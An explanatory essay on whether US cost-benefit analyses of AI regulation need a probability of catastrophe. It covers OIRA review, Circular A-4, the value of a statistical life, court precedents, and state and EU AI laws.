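# Do Cost-Benefit Analyses of AI Regulation Need a Probability of Catastrophe?

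## Where a probability enters a cost-benefit analysis of regulation

Cost-benefit analysis of regulation compares what a proposed rule would achieve with what it would cost, in money as far as possible. Many rules guard against harms that may not happen, so the analyst multiplies the size of the harm by its probability. This step is difficult for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and officials fear that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because humans lose control of them. An agency that wrote a rule to prevent such a catastrophe would normally have to weigh it like any other rule, but there is no agreed probability to use. How much this matters depends on where the probability would enter the calculation.

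### The analysis and its reviewers

In the United States, agencies make this comparison in a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) traces the requirement to prepare one back more than 40 years. Its current basis is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993.

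The agency that wants a rule writes the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget, reviews it. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, by OIRA's acting administrator (Clark, 2025), lays out the steps for agencies new to the process. OIRA first decides whether a planned rule is "significant". A rule qualifies if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It can also qualify by raising a novel legal or policy issue, which an AI rule could easily do. The agency then submits its complete draft, including the analysis, and OIRA generally has up to 90 days to circulate it within the executive branch and send back comments. The agency may not publish the rule before the review ends. If the administrator finds the analysis inadequate, or thinks it fails to justify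 the standard the agency chose, he can return the draft with a letter, which OIRA generally makes public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA reviews a significant rule both when it is proposed and in its final form.

Independent regulatory agencies were outside this system until Executive Order 14215 brought them in. Clark lists the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those that now have to comply. The Federal Reserve remains exempt only for monetary policy. OIRA would therefore review an AI rule from any of these bodies if it judged the rule significant. It would not review a law passed by Congress, since the order covers agency actions.

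Clark refers agencies to Circular A-4 for the method. This is the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, and its 2003 version is back in use after the administration rescinded a 2023 replacement. He says one purpose of the analysis is to learn whether the "quantified and non-quantified benefits" of an action are likely to justify its costs. An analysis can therefore include benefits without numbers, and agencies often do this. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, reports that many of those for major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some quantify no benefits. She does not know how much of this is due to missing data, lack of time or fear of undermining a policy that the administration favours. An AI rule whose main benefit was unquantified would not be unusual. This is evidence that a missing number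 does not by itself stop a rule, but not that the decisions made without one were good.

### The price of a small risk

Agencies weigh a lower risk of death against compliance costs by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, summed until the cuts add up to one expected death averted. Suppose a rule lowers the risk of dying by one in a million for each of two million people. On average, the rule would prevent two deaths, so it saves two statistical lives, although nobody can say who would have died and possibly nobody would have. If each of the two million would pay $14.20 for the reduction, together they would pay $28.4 million, or $14.2 million per statistical life.

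The people in the example are invented, but $14.2 million is the current value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes; in 2012 it was $9.1 million. Other agencies may use different values. The 2003 Circular A-4 cites academic estimates of between $1 million and $10 million but, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* points out, does not recommend a particular value.

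The Department of Transportation stresses that the figure values reductions in risk rather than life itself. For low-probability risks, such as a one-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in a car crash, the Department assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk. For a one-in-ten chance of death, the same proportion would have each person pay $1.42 million, which most people do not have. An analyst therefore could not simply apply the figure to a rule that removed a large chance of catastrophe.

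The arithmetic still works for a tiny change in the probability of a huge disaster. Suppose a rule cuts one in a million from the probability of an event that would kill all 340 million people in a country. Each person's risk falls by the same amount, so the rule saves 340 statistical lives, a benefit of about $4.8 billion. A road safety rule that prevented 340 separate deaths would have the same benefit. Many people would think the end of a country worse than 340 separate deaths, even after allowing for its low probability, and the calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Anyone who objects on those grounds has to put a larger loss into the calculation.

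### Baseline probability and change in probability

The basic formula is short:

*expected benefit = change in probability × loss averted*

The expected benefit of a rule is (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*, where *p₀* is the probability of the harm over a stated period if the agency does not adopt the rule, *p₁* is the probability if it does, and *L* is the loss. The baseline probability, *p₀*, affects the expected benefit only through its difference from *p₁*.

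Suppose an old dam above a town has a 1% chance of failing in the next ten years, and a failure would do $1 billion of damage. One possible rule would make the owner rebuild the spillway for $5 million, which would cut the chance of failure to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points has an expected benefit of $8 million, so the rule is worth its cost. Another rule would only make the owner file inspection reports, at a cost of $2 million over the ten years. It would cut the chance to 0.9%, for an expected benefit of $1 million, so it is not worth its cost. The baseline is 1% in both cases, so an official who knew it precisely, but didn't know how much each rule would reduce it, could not choose between them.

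The baseline does set an upper limit on a rule's benefit. A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so no rule for this dam can be worth more than $10 million in averted damage. The benefit can be negative, though, because a badly designed rule can raise the probability of the harm. An AI rule could do this if it held back careful developers and let careless ones take the lead.

Agencies that deal with everyday hazards build the same distinction into their formulas. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, give the US road safety regulator's general formula for vehicle standards: target population × effectiveness × willingness to pay. The target population is the baseline, the number of people killed or injured in the relevant crashes. Effectiveness is the share of those deaths and injuries that the required equipment would prevent.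 For a rule on a cancer-causing chemical, the corresponding formula is the fall in exposure × the cancer risk per unit of exposure × willingness to pay.

They write that effectiveness is typically the hardest of these quantities to estimate. This is true even for cars, where the regulator can use computer simulations, expert panels and laboratory crash tests with dummies. Debate about AI risk tends to focus instead on the probability of catastrophe, and researchers who survey AI experts mostly ask about that probability. Even a good estimate of it would not show how much a licensing scheme or a testing requirement would reduce it.

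The estimate needs a further adjustment when some manufacturers already fit the equipment. Suppose crashes of a certain kind kill 900 people a year, a fifth of cars carry a device, and the device prevents half of such deaths. Aiken and Brumbaugh's correction divides the 900 by one minus the product of usage and effectiveness, which gives the 1,000 deaths that would occur if no car had the device. A rule that put it in the remaining four-fifths of cars would save 400 lives, whereas halving the recorded 900 deaths would give 450. Similarly, where AI companies already run the safety tests that a rule would demand, and would go on running them without it, the analysis should include the effect of those tests in the baseline and not count it as a benefit of the rule.

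The starting point of vehicle safety analysis transfers less easily. It begins with what Aiken and Brumbaugh call a "body count", and they acknowledge that this limits its use for emerging risks that have yet to appear in the historical record. Environmental regulators depend less on a count because they can use a dose–response function, the measured relation between exposure and illness, to calculate deaths that nobody has individually observed. Their rules also have larger estimated benefits. From fiscal 2007 through 2016, the Department of Transportation on its own issued 27 major rules with estimated benefits of $22.3 billion to $40.8 billion, while the Environmental Protection Agency issued 39 with estimated benefits of $194.3 billion to $687.0 billion. Part of the gap exists because air pollution rules protect very large populations, but Aiken and Brumbaugh suspect that the environmental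 agency's established methods of risk assessment also contribute. If they are right, a rule's estimated benefits depend partly on how well developed the science of the hazard is. An AI catastrophe has neither a body count nor anything like a dose–response function.

### The other side of the ledger

The analyst weighs the expected benefit against the costs. Clark lists compliance spending, government administration, and losses to consumers and producers, and he calls opportunity cost "the comprehensive cost principle". Under that principle, the forgone benefits of AI count as costs of an AI rule. If a rule keeps a system off the market for a year, and the system would have sped up drug research or made some service cheaper, the analyst has to count the benefits lost that year as a cost of the rule. A delay costs less than a permanent loss, so the analyst also has to judge which one the rule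 would cause.

Robinson would classify the effects somewhat differently, counting the resources spent on compliance as costs and all outcomes, good and bad, as positive or negative benefits. If a rule averts $10 billion of expected loss, costs $4 billion in compliance and forgoes $3 billion of AI's benefits, the net benefit is $3 billion under either method. But the ratio of benefits to costs is about 1.4 if the forgone $3 billion counts as a cost and 1.75 if it counts as a negative benefit. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a version since withdrawn, warned against such ratios partly because they depend on how effects are classified.

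### Which catastrophe, and by when

"Catastrophe" has to be defined as a loss of a stated size before anyone can estimate its probability. It could mean an event that does at least $100 billion of damage, an event that kills at least a million people, or human extinction, and the probabilities of these can differ greatly. Extinction cannot be more likely than an event that kills at least a million people, because every extinction would also be such an event. If one expert puts the probability of "AI catastrophe" at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, they may only be defining the word differently.

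The probability and the loss in the formula must refer to the same event. Multiplying the probability of $100 billion in damage by the value of everyone's life would enormously overstate the benefit of regulation. An analyst can avoid this error by dividing the possible losses into bands that do not overlap, estimating how much the regulation changes the probability of each band, multiplying each change by the typical loss in that band, and adding up the results. This method requires several probabilities, rather than the single one usually given in public debate.

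The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. A hazard with a constant 0.1% chance of striking each year has about a 1% chance of striking within ten years and about a 9.5% chance within a century. Few people expect the risk from AI to stay constant, so a probability without a date is even harder to use. A longer period also includes later losses, which are discounted more heavily. Clark has agencies summarise their estimates at discount rates of 7% and 3% a year. At those rates, a $1 billion loss averted in ten years is worth $508 million or $744 million today, and the same loss averted in fifty years is worth $34 million or $228 million.

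### Degrees of not knowing

A probability can be stated more or less definitely, and people who argue about AI risk often slip from one form to another. A point probability is a single best estimate, such as the 1% for the dam. A range, say 0.1% to 5%, gives a range of expected benefits, and it may leave the decision open if the rule's expected benefits exceed its costs at the top of the range but not at the bottom. However, an analyst who is willing to weight the values within the range can average them. Equal weight on 0.1% and 5% gives 2.55%, which can be used in the expected-benefit formula just as a point probability would be.

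A floor is a lower bound asserted without a best estimate, such as "at least 0.1%". If a rule's benefits exceed its costs at the floor, they also do at every higher value, which is why floors appeal to people who distrust precise estimates. But a floor on the baseline probability isn't enough to work out how much a rule would change it. The dam's inspection reports remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, but another rule might remove none.

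Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty about outcomes to which nobody can assign defensible probabilities. It differs from a very wide range. Someone who says "somewhere between 0% and 100%, each value equally likely" has assigned probabilities and could calculate an average of 50%, while someone in Knightian uncertainty thinks there are no grounds for weighting the values equally or in any other way.

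### Four positions

People who disagree about whether an analysis of an AI rule needs a probability of catastrophe mostly hold one of these views:

- Agencies need an explicit probability. Any decision about the rule implies some view of the odds, and an agency that states its view lets others check and correct it.
- A break-even probability is enough. The agency works out how large the change in probability would have to be for benefits to equal costs, and then judges only whether the true change is likely to be larger.
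- No usable probability exists. The available estimates rest on too little evidence for an agency to put them, or a judgment that depends on them, into a regulatory analysis.
- The decision rule should not use a probability. Officials should choose by some other test, for instance by comparing the worst outcomes that each option allows.

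## What official guidance and courts require when the probability is unknown

US law has no general rule that an agency must state the probability of the harm it wants to prevent. Under White House guidance, agencies should provide probabilities, especially for rules with the largest effects, but may omit them when the science is too uncertain. Courts ask for a reasoned explanation. They have upheld a rule whose main benefit the agency had not quantified, because the agency had explained its reasoning, and have rejected rules where the agency ignored effects it could have estimated.

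OIRA enforces Circular A-4 through its reviews, and nobody outside the government can sue an agency simply for departing from the circular. A company or campaign group that challenges a rule has to rely on the statute that authorizes it or on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency actions. The regulatory impact analysis still matters in court because the agency usually relies on it to explain its decision.

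### Probabilities in the 2003 circular

Under the "Treatment of Uncertainty" section of the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies should supply "a quantitative analysis characterizing the probabilities of the relevant outcomes" and then put an economic value on those outcomes. The premise is that analysts may not know exactly what a rule will do but can often estimate how likely its possible consequences are. When the Office of Management and Budget announced the circular, it listed among the improvements probability analysis for important rules where the science is uncertain.

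The circular requires more analysis for larger rules. For a smaller rule, an agency may be able to describe the main uncertainties in words or run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result changes. For a rule with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, the agency must present a formal quantitative analysis. This is usually a computer simulation that uses data or expert judgment to produce a probability distribution of benefits and costs, which the agency summarises with a mean or median and a range. A worst-case estimate isn't normally enough, because the agency can't calculate an expected value from it alone. An agency therefore could not satisfy this requirement by describing only human extinction.

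An AI rule could reach the $1 billion a year threshold through its benefits alone. By the earlier arithmetic, removing a one-in-a-million chance that everyone in a country of 340 million people dies is worth about $4.8 billion, so removing a chance of about one in 4.8 million each year would be enough. Unless the rule's costs or other effects already make it reach that threshold, the probability that the agency doesn't know could determine whether the strictest requirement applies.

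The circular makes an exception when scientific uncertainty is so large that an agency can only present separate scenarios, without estimating the likelihood of each. Its example is an environmental effect with only a few studies, whose results diverge strongly. Suppose a testing requirement for AI models costs $2 billion. In one scenario, the models are harmless and society loses the $2 billion. In another, the tests reveal a fault that would have caused $100 billion of damage, and the net benefit is $98 billion. The agency may publish both results, along with any evidence that one is more likely than the other. This satisfies the guidance, but the official who decides must still choose how to weigh the two scenarios.

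The circular does not explain how this exception fits with the duty for billion-dollar rules. The most natural reading is that an agency should do the formal analysis for whatever it can quantify, such as compliance costs, and use scenarios for the rest. The agency can also consider waiting for better data as an alternative, as long as it counts the costs of delay. For benefits it cannot quantify, it can use break-even analysis.

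### The 2023 revision

When the Office of Management and Budget rewrote the circular in 2023, it kept the exception for scenarios and made clear that it covers economic as well as scientific uncertainty. It weakened the duty for billion-dollar rules, which now needed a formal analysis only "when feasible and appropriate". But it also told agencies not to leave out an effect just because any estimate would be highly uncertain, since an estimate based on the available evidence is often more accurate than assuming that the effect is zero. In the same paragraph, the Office urged particular care with "highly speculative" effects, so both people who worry about an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss it could cite the paragraph for support.

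The two versions differ more on attitudes to risk. The 2003 circular has agencies assume, in general, that society is risk neutral, so that a 1% chance of losing $100 is exactly as bad as losing $1 for certain. The 2023 version had them allow for risk aversion where this was practicable and mattered to the result. One method it offered was to calculate the certain income that people would value as highly as their uncertain one:

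*certainty-equivalent income* = [*p* × *α*^(1−*ε*) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(1−*ε*))

Here *p* is the probability of the loss, *α* is the share of income that remains after it, and *ε* measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Normal income is set at 1. The office used 1.4 for *ε* when weighting incomes, though it noted that estimates for risk aversion vary. With that value, a 1% chance of losing half one's income is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.8%, while the expected loss is 0.5%. A 1% chance of losing nine-tenths is as bad as a certain loss of about 3.7%, while the expected loss is 0.9%.

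Risk aversion therefore makes averting a catastrophe worth much more than its expected value, but the analyst still needs *p*. The formula also implies that, as the remaining income approaches zero, people would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of the loss, so an agency can't use it in such extreme cases to decide how much a rule should cost. The office acknowledged a related difficulty in measuring what people would pay to avoid unprecedented risks or risks that fall mainly on future generations.

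### The text in force, and the cap on costs

The 2003 circular applies today. *Executive Order 14192*, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Andrew Stawasz, a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, confirms in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that agencies and OIRA follow the 2003 version, but adds that reinstating it may have been unlawful. The 2023 changes could return under another president. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) expect some of the Biden administration's innovations to reappear, perhaps modified. Both helped run OIRA under President George W. Bush, when it issued the 2003 circular.

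The same executive order imposes requirements that apply to a new rule however probable the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. For fiscal 2025, the order required the total added cost of all new regulations, net of repeals, to be "significantly less than zero", and for later years the budget director sets each agency a limit. Because these limits apply only to costs, an AI rule with an enormous expected benefit would count against them as much as a useless rule that cost the same. However, the order exempts regulations issued with respect to national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions, and an agency might fit some AI rules under those headings.

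In October 2025 Clark, OIRA's acting administrator, added guidance on repeals, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. It shortens the review of most repeals to a presumptive maximum of 28 days and lists benefits that agencies should consider when they remove a rule, such as greater freedom for people and firms to pursue their own interests. Agencies should quantify this benefit where possible and may otherwise assess it in words. Clark says a rule on pesticide disposal needs numbers because disposal costs are easy to calculate, but a purely qualitative analysis would be enough for a rule on the American flag on wine labels.

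Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, is harsher about the memo, arguing in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that it effectively directs OIRA to ignore good analysis showing that a repeal is costly. The text doesn't go that far, since Clark warns agencies not to rely only on qualitative grounds "when quantification is possible". Stawasz objects more specifically that treating freedom as a separate benefit counts the same gain twice. If a repeal lets consumers buy more goods or pay less for them, ordinary estimates of willingness to pay already include that gain.

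Stawasz also points out that the cost of repealing a rule is normally the loss of its benefits. Suppose an agency required tests of AI models because it thought they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by an amount it could not estimate. Repealing the requirement would give developers more freedom but reduce protection, and the agency might be unable to quantify either effect. OIRA's memo lists greater freedom among the special benefits of deregulation but has no matching entry for lost protection. The agency would still have to address its earlier finding, however. Stawasz cites *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

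### What the courts have asked for

The Supreme Court came closest to demanding a probability in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe. It did not estimate how many workers the old limit would kill. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the justices, concluded that the agency first had to find that the existing limit left a "significant" risk. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour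 significant.

But Stevens also wrote that the agency had "no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm". It could rely on reputable scientific opinion and make assumptions that risked too much protection rather than too little. Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought that even with this leeway, the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers, who would remain exposed until the evidence improved. In 1987 the agency readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the leukaemia risk.

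The plurality was interpreting one workplace safety statute, so its significant-risk requirement would not automatically apply to an agency regulating AI. If it did, the agency would be in a worse position than the benzene regulators, who could eventually estimate a risk from studies of exposed workers. There are no comparable data for an AI catastrophe.

An agency also can't count a benefit as nothing because its value is uncertain. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), a federal appeals court considered fuel economy standards for vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, had given no monetary value to the carbon dioxide emissions that the standards would prevent, because published estimates varied too much. The court said the value was "certainly not zero", noted that NHTSA had put monetary values on other uncertain effects, and sent the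 standards back to the agency. Later lawsuits have tested the values that agencies did assign to carbon.

The reasoning would help someone who challenged an AI rule for being too weak, if the agency had counted the compliance costs but implicitly treated the reduction in catastrophic risk as zero. It wouldn't settle the case, though, because the fuel-economy regulator knew that better fuel economy would reduce emissions and was unsure only about the value of avoiding each tonne. An agency writing an AI rule may not know whether the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe at all.

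Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, distinguish between failing to supply a number and failing to explain why it is missing. *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) concerned a rule that let large, long-term shareholders put their own candidates for the board into a company's voting materials. The court threw it out, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had neither estimated certain costs adequately nor explained why it couldn't. The Commission had also failed to work out how far the new procedure would replace existing election contests rather than add to them, so it could not know whether the rule would cause enough additional contests to be worthwhile. The missing quantity was a change from the baseline, and an analyst of an AI rule would also need to estimate such a change.

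In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the same court upheld a rule that made more investment funds register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and report data to it. The challengers objected that the agency had not put a precise number on the data's value in preventing financial crises. The court answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and accepted a discussion of the benefits in words, though the agency still had to explain why the data would help. Of the cases here, this is the most useful precedent for an AI reporting rule, because the benefit was a smaller chance of a rare disaster and nobody could say how much smaller.

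*MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) dealt directly with likelihood. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Council, a group of financial regulators, and let it place a company under stricter supervision if the company's distress could threaten national financial stability. The Council designated the insurer MetLife for this supervision. It analysed what might follow if MetLife got into serious trouble, but maintained that it did not have to assess how likely that trouble was. A federal trial judge rescinded the designation, partly because the Council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance had treated a company's vulnerability to distress as a separate question from the damage its distress would do, and the Council had dropped the first question. The judge also faulted the Council for assuming large losses without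 projecting their size, and for refusing to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The Council lost on likelihood because it had departed from its guidance without explanation. An AI agency that promised to assess how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, and then looked only at how bad the catastrophe would be, could be challenged on the same ground. But the decision didn't establish that every regulator has to estimate the probability of a disaster, or even that the Council had to state one as a figure.

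Since then, courts have paid more attention to whether benefits justify costs. Graham and Noe trace this largely to *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. They argue that *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, strengthens the trend. They favour cost-benefit analysis and admit that their time at OIRA may have biased them, but they can point to recent rulings against agencies. In 2023 an appeals court struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry tracking devices, because its insignificant benefits bore no rational relationship to its financial cost and the loss of privacy. In 2026 a federal court in Texas vacated a Federal Trade Commission rule that had tripled the cost of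 notifying the government about mergers, because the Commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs.

That last case should worry anyone drafting an AI reporting rule, since the benefit of such a rule would also be largely better information for the government. But it is a trial court's decision, and it required a reasonable relationship between benefits and costs, not a probability. In *Michigan* itself, the Supreme Court expressly declined to require a formal analysis that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. OIRA cites *Michigan* for the Court's "emphasis" on quantifying costs, which overstates what the Court decided.

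An agency without an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could therefore defend a rule in court. It would have to explain how the harm could happen, what evidence there is, why it can't responsibly put a number on the risk, and why it expects the rule to reduce that risk. Its defence would be weakest if it relied only on the size of the catastrophe, or if it had ignored a workable estimation method that critics suggested.

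### Analyses of actual AI rules

Governments have so far regulated AI without including a probability of catastrophe in their analyses. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. It discussed the benefits, such as safer products and better protection of fundamental rights, mainly in words. It focused on the use of AI in areas like hiring, credit and policing. It did not weigh the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, because the European Parliament and the member states added those in later negotiations.

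The US Department of Commerce took a similar approach in September 2024, when it proposed that companies developing the most powerful models report regularly on their work and their safety tests. The department estimated the paperwork involved and expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It described the benefit as information the government needed for national defence, but did not estimate how much the reports would reduce any risk. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. The department justified these controls by citing the danger that adversaries would use AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and military planning, again without giving a probability. It never finalised the reporting proposal, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the diffusion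 rule.

These examples are weak evidence that a US court would accept such an analysis for a costly domestic rule, because a statute exempts export controls from much of the Administrative Procedure Act and the reporting proposal never reached a court.

Legislatures have more freedom than agencies because they don't have to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for OIRA. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025,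 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Words like "material" and "unreasonable" imply some judgment of likelihood, but neither legislature attached a number to them. Both laws identify the models they cover partly by the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can measure. The EU's AI Act does the same for general-purpose models, although it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

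The definitions at least specify the event whose probability an analyst would have to estimate. Fifty statistical lives are worth about $710 million at the Department of Transportation's value, so the two parts of California's definition describe losses of roughly similar size. Both losses are far smaller than human extinction, so an analyst could not use the probability of extinction as an estimate of the probability of either.

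## The case for stating an explicit probability

US law lets an agency describe a catastrophe in words alone, but some people think it should state a probability, however rough. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued for this in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about events that could end civilization. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner thought cost-benefit analysis could help with such events even if its estimates were "only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation".

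Posner applied the method to asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. His argument still applies to AI because it is about how officials decide, whatever the hazard.

### The probability behind a decision

An official who adopts or rejects a rule acts on some view of the odds, even if she never states it. Suppose a testing requirement for AI models costs $2 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage, 5,000 times the annual cost. If the official wants the benefits to exceed the costs, adopting the requirement means acting as if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000, and rejecting it means acting as if it lowers the probability by less. Leaving the probability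 out of the analysis only hides this assumption.

The general argument for stating a probability comes from Bayesian decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had given each outcome a probability and a value and then picked the option with the highest expected value. One condition is that someone who would prefer a rule whether AI proved dangerous or harmless should prefer it before she knows which is true. A probability in this theory is a degree of belief, so an official can have one without any record of past catastrophes. If she claims to have none, a Bayesian will reply that she either hasn't examined her beliefs or is making inconsistent choices.

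Once the official writes the probability down, other people can check it. Posner checked the probabilities implied by government budgets. According to Reason magazine's report of one of his talks, he valued the loss from an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, and calculated that current spending on the threat implied an annual probability of 1 in 769 million. Astronomers put the probability at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. By his figures, the government was spending about $3.9 million a year against an expected annual loss of $30 million to $60 million.

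That comparison assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the benefit would be $3 million to $6 million a year, and the budget would be about right. A budget implies a change in probability, but Posner compared it with a baseline probability. His method also needs an independent estimate to compare with the implied one. For a bioterrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans, he calculated that spending implied a probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but he didn't estimate the true figure. Reason's reporter concluded that it was much harder to call that spending inadequate.

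A better example of correction is the collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started in 2000. On one hypothesis, it could create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all the matter it touched until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely on theoretical grounds. Two teams also calculated upper bounds on the probability from the fact that the Moon has survived natural cosmic rays. As Parson recounts, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the bound at 1 in 500 million a year, and Brookhaven's own team put it at 1 in 500,000. Anyone could multiply these bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get up to 12 expected deaths a year from the CERN bound and up to 12,000 from the Brookhaven bound. Few people would approve a physics experiment that might kill 12,000 people a year on average, even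 though a risk of 1 in 500,000 sounds small. Nobody could have raised that objection if the experts had said only that the disaster was "vanishingly unlikely". Later theoretical work strengthened the case that it is impossible.

However, we can't always infer an official's beliefs from her decisions. She may reject an AI rule because she thinks it won't work, because she lacks the legal authority or because her budget has run out, and none of these reasons implies that she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. The inference also assumes that she is trying to maximise expected value. Posner's supporters can accept all this and still ask her to state her probability, because outsiders can't work it out from a decision that could have had several reasons.

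Parson is less convinced that Posner showed how to find the probability. He agrees that all four risks deserve more attention, but says Posner reached that conclusion through separate arguments for each risk, and that Posner's general analytic claims "do not hold up well". Asteroid impact was the only one of the four with a probability distribution that scientists could estimate objectively. Posner did not attempt a probability for abrupt climate change. His book therefore makes a good case for wanting a probability, but it is weak evidence that an analyst can produce a usable one where the science doesn't already supply it.

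### Comparing AI with pandemics and earthquakes

Governments have to divide limited money among ways of preventing disasters. Suppose a health ministry can spend $1 billion on disease surveillance that would remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of a pandemic costing $5 trillion. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion. For the same money, a housing ministry can strengthen buildings and halve the damage from an earthquake that has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in losses. That benefit is $1 billion. A third ministry wants $1 billion to test AI models and says only that a catastrophe would be very serious. The finance minister can't rank its request against the other two. If the ministry said that testing would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss, the expected benefit would be $500 million and the request would rank last. At 1 in 1,000, it would rank first. Economists who model how much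 to spend on AI safety, such as Charles Jones, also have to assume a figure like this.

The comparison matters even more if the disasters are very large. According to the American Economic Association's summary of *Averting Catastrophes* by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, each possible global catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. Governments should therefore consider them together, but cost-benefit analyses usually take one at a time. For example, if people would give up 25% of national income to remove any one of five catastrophic risks, five separate analyses could justify spending 125% of national income. An analyst who considers the risks together needs some probability for each, including AI.

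Numbers can also make unlike things look comparable. Parson puts the expected deaths from asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, almost all from the largest and rarest events. Brookhaven's 12,000 makes the collider look worse than all asteroids combined, but it is an upper bound and the asteroid figure is an estimate. Similarly, a geologist can base the probability of an earthquake on a long record of earlier ones, while a probability of AI catastrophe today would be mostly someone's judgment. Critics of AI forecasts consider such judgments too unreliable to use at all. A Bayesian would answer that the finance minister has to divide the money this year anyway, and that giving her a wide range for AI and a narrow one for earthquakes would show her how much less anyone knows about AI.

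Stating a probability doesn't always justify more protection. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) considered whether to move people away from coasts exposed to tsunamis. This would save more lives than warning systems, but he thought it would usually cost more than it was worth, because the annual cost has to be weighed against the annual expected loss, and destructive tsunamis are rare in any one place. People who think fears about AI are exaggerated therefore have the same reason as anyone else to want the probability stated.

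### Effects without a number

Posner also thought that people neglect dangers they can't quantify. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes him as saying that people find it hard to take an event seriously when no historical record shows how often it happens. The effect could be stronger in a regulatory analysis, because the costs of a rule usually come with a dollar figure and a busy official may look mainly at the totals.

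In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a final rule limiting nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines and declined to quantify or monetize the health benefits. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) call this a substantial departure from about 30 years of practice. The agency cited uncertainty about how much illness a given concentration of pollution causes, its models of air quality and the value of preventing early deaths. It described possible health effects in words and said it would review its methods and seek peer review before estimating such effects again, "even for informational purposes". The resulting analysis gives dollar amounts for small costs and savings to businesses but no figure for the deaths and hospital admissions that a stricter rule would have prevented.

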